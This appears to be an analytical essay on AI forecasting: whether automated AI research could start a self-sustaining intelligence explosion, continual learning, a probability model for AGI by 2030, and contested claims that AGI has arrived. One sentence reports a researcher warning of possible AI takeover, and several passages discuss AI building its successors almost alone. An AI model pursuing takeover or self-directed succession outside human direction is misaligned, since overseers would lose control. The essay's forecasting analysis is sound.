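AI can make research faster without starting an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the feedback loop that an explosion would need. Better AI systems amount to a larger research workforce, which builds still better systems and so enlarges the workforce again. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

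Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that researchers can measure. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

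return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

Here the return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5, which means that an algorithmic improvement equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 15 points. Nobody has measured how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, but the condition requires a response of 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

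Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If Anthropic's staff have since become four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). At that rate, each point of improvement eventually leads to only about 0.6 of another, so the effect dies away. Reaching the threshold would have required the staff to become nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

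The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on uncertain growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, rather than threefold. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. On the other hand, OpenAI says that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort as a whole is now growing sixfold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to 25 per cent.

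The average also hides any recent change. If most of the fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added as much as 17 per cent, which is above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. METR's report, published two months after their paper, makes that more plausible. But METR measured progress while Anthropic was also adding computing power, so its twofold figure doesn't show that the loop would continue by itself.

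By May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. In August 2025, experts had given a median 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters 8 per cent, to a less dramatic change: that the growth of effective computing power, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029.

### Whether faster research would find a new way to learn

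The four-year gap between Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts can be expressed as a difference in research speed. If Patel was right in June 2025 that continual learning needed seven more years of research at the usual pace, about 5.6 years of that work remained when METR published its report in November 2026. If AI made the research 1.7 times as fast from then on, researchers would find the method in early 2030. To find it by the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo predicted, they would have to average 2.6 times the usual pace. That is well above METR's estimate of AI's current contribution, but not absurd if the speed-up keeps growing.

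This calculation assumes that AI speeds up every kind of research equally, which Patel doubts. Cunningham and colleagues share his concern and distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving a score on an AI research benchmark, from the broad capabilities that most jobs require. AI agents might become very good at making training cheaper and still fail to make the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. Research would then accelerate within AI companies, but AI would get little better at editing the interview show.

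Narrow research might lead to a broad discovery. Cunningham and colleagues imagine an AI system that is only trying to raise benchmark scores but discovers an efficient way for models to update their weights during deployment. Kokotajlo predicts the same kind of discovery on a larger scale. The search for continual learning suits AI agents better than Patel's argument suggests, because researchers can score much of the work automatically. An agent can change a training method, run it on a small model and, within hours, measure what the model learned and what it forgot. It could run thousands of these experiments even if it could not learn on the job itself.

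It would be harder to test whether the winning method still worked in a very large model after months of use, because such tests take a lot of computing power, which AI researchers can't replace by thinking faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. If a company had enough computing power for only ten large experiments at a time, a million AI researchers would be useful mainly for choosing which ten to run.

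That choice requires research taste, and the evidence on whether AI models have it is mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models released in 2025. But choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than deciding that the whole project rests on the wrong idea. Judging by OpenAI's data, people still do nearly all of the high-level planning.

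Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten and joined Millidge in the discussion with Patel, thinks the outcome depends on how far today's recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the best learner is close to today's models, many AI researchers making small improvements would probably reach it. If it works in a completely different way, as Sutton believes, they could perfect the current recipe and get no closer to it.

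Kokotajlo's mechanism is therefore plausible, and his reply to Patel looks stronger than it did in 2025 because AI now does a large share of the work he expected it to do. But the published evidence shows AI speeding up known kinds of research, and AI has not yet produced a new way of learning.

### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows how the disagreement affects a forecast of AGI by 2030. The numbers in it are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that AGI requires weight updating after release, q the chance that someone solves this by 2030, and r the chance that everything else is ready by then. If the three are independent, the chance of AGI by 2030 is:

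P = r[(1 − p) + pq]

The bracket adds the two ways to succeed. Either AGI doesn't require weight updating, or it does and someone has solved it. If r is 0.5, the results for three possible forecasters are:

| Belief about weight updating | p | q | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably needed and hard to solve | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Probably not needed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Probably needed, but AI researchers will solve it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.42 |

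The forecaster who thinks weight updating is unnecessary and the one who expects AI to solve the problem of weight updating give almost the same probability, 0.43 and 0.42, for different reasons. If new experiments proved that weight updating was essential, the first forecaster's estimate would fall to 0.15, while the second's would fall only to 0.40.

A breakthrough in continual learning would affect them differently too. Raising q by 0.1 adds 4 percentage points to the result if p is 0.8, but only 1 point if p is 0.2. No breakthrough can lift P above r, so someone who expects computing power to run short, or thinks models will remain unreliable, can be pessimistic about 2030 without a view on continual learning.

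The least realistic assumption is that r and q are independent. If AI takes over AI research, it should speed up both the search for continual learning and everything else. For example, suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, automated research works well, so r is 0.8 and q is 0.6. In the other it disappoints, so r is 0.2 and q is zero. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.3, but with p at 0.8 the chance of AGI by 2030 is 0.29 instead of 0.22. Nearly all of that chance comes from the future in which automated research works. If one development could remove several obstacles at once, a forecaster who estimates each obstacle separately will tend to underestimate the chance of AGI.

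### Gradual progress or a jump

The views also imply different patterns of progress. If scaling is enough, general ability should keep rising fairly steadily, with new skills appearing along the way. The memory route should bring many small gains as firms accumulate notes and developers improve their harnesses. Sutton and Javed expect their agents to start out worse than language models and overtake them later.

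Patel expects some warning before the jump in the value of models, because companies have good reason to release a crude version of continual learning before they have a proper solution. He also thinks the chance of AGI in any given year will fall sharply after 2030 if it hasn't arrived by then. Companies have been increasing the computing power used in training more than fourfold a year and can't do so for much longer, so further progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms. In short, he expects AGI either this decade or at an unpredictable time in the decades after it.

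An AI's economic value can jump even if its ability improves steadily. Suppose an AI editor's work improves by the same small amount each month. An interview show will keep its human editor until the AI's work is good enough, and then it may switch completely. If hundreds of shows have similar standards, they will all switch at about the same time. The change will feel sudden to the editors, even though the model improved no faster than before.

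John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines Lab, told Patel in September that progress could continue in cycles. A new model amazes people, some of them call it AGI, and after a month of use it seems stupid. Its weak points then limit everything else. He thought such limits already explained why research had not sped up dramatically, since a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive. Millidge described a more extreme version, in which models become very good at anything people can turn into a benchmark but never transfer those skills to the real world. He considered it unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent.

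The AI Futures Project expects each improvement to bring the next one sooner once AI does the research. It also expects an AI that could replace researchers to be followed soon by one that could do all white-collar work. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned in November of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi. Anthropic's June essay described three possible futures: progress slows, AI does most of the research under human direction, or AI builds its successors almost alone.

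The gradual and explosive predictions are much the same for the first year or so. If the pace of progress doubles once and stays there, Anthropic gets two years' worth of improvement in each calendar year, whereas if the pace doubles every year, it gets two years' worth in the first year and four in the second. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to distinguish these paths, so the speed-up in late 2027 will be much more informative than the one reported in 2026.

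### The claims that AGI has arrived

Some people think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Both men run companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, points out that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

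Without a definition of AGI, nobody can show that Huang and Brockman are wrong. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) explains how much the term's meaning has shifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates generality from the level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the early language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do almost anything. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. By that standard, Huang and Brockman are right, but their claims came several years after AGI arrived.

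Joscha Bach, who was working on AGI before companies took up the term, judges a system by how it learns. He expects a truly intelligent machine to be much more compact than a person, to be trained on far less text than a person reads, and to learn and reason much better. No language model is close to this, since even a modest one has been trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He thought it still lacked a creative spark.

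The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and concluded that the field has no generally accepted test. Astra does extremely well on the hardest mathematics, but by OpenAI's own figures it scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of practical work. Nobody had tried it on many of the other proposed tests. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They would accept success on eight as strong evidence that a system was general.

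The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra helped check the proof, but a more capable, unreleased model had produced it, so producing the proof can't count as one of Astra's abilities.

Astra also fails both of the AI Futures Project's definitions, because OpenAI still employs human researchers and Astra can't yet do all white-collar work. It fails Patel's definition too. If the interview show hired Astra as an editor, Agüera y Arcas could call it AGI on its first day, but Patel would wait six months to see whether it had learned the job.
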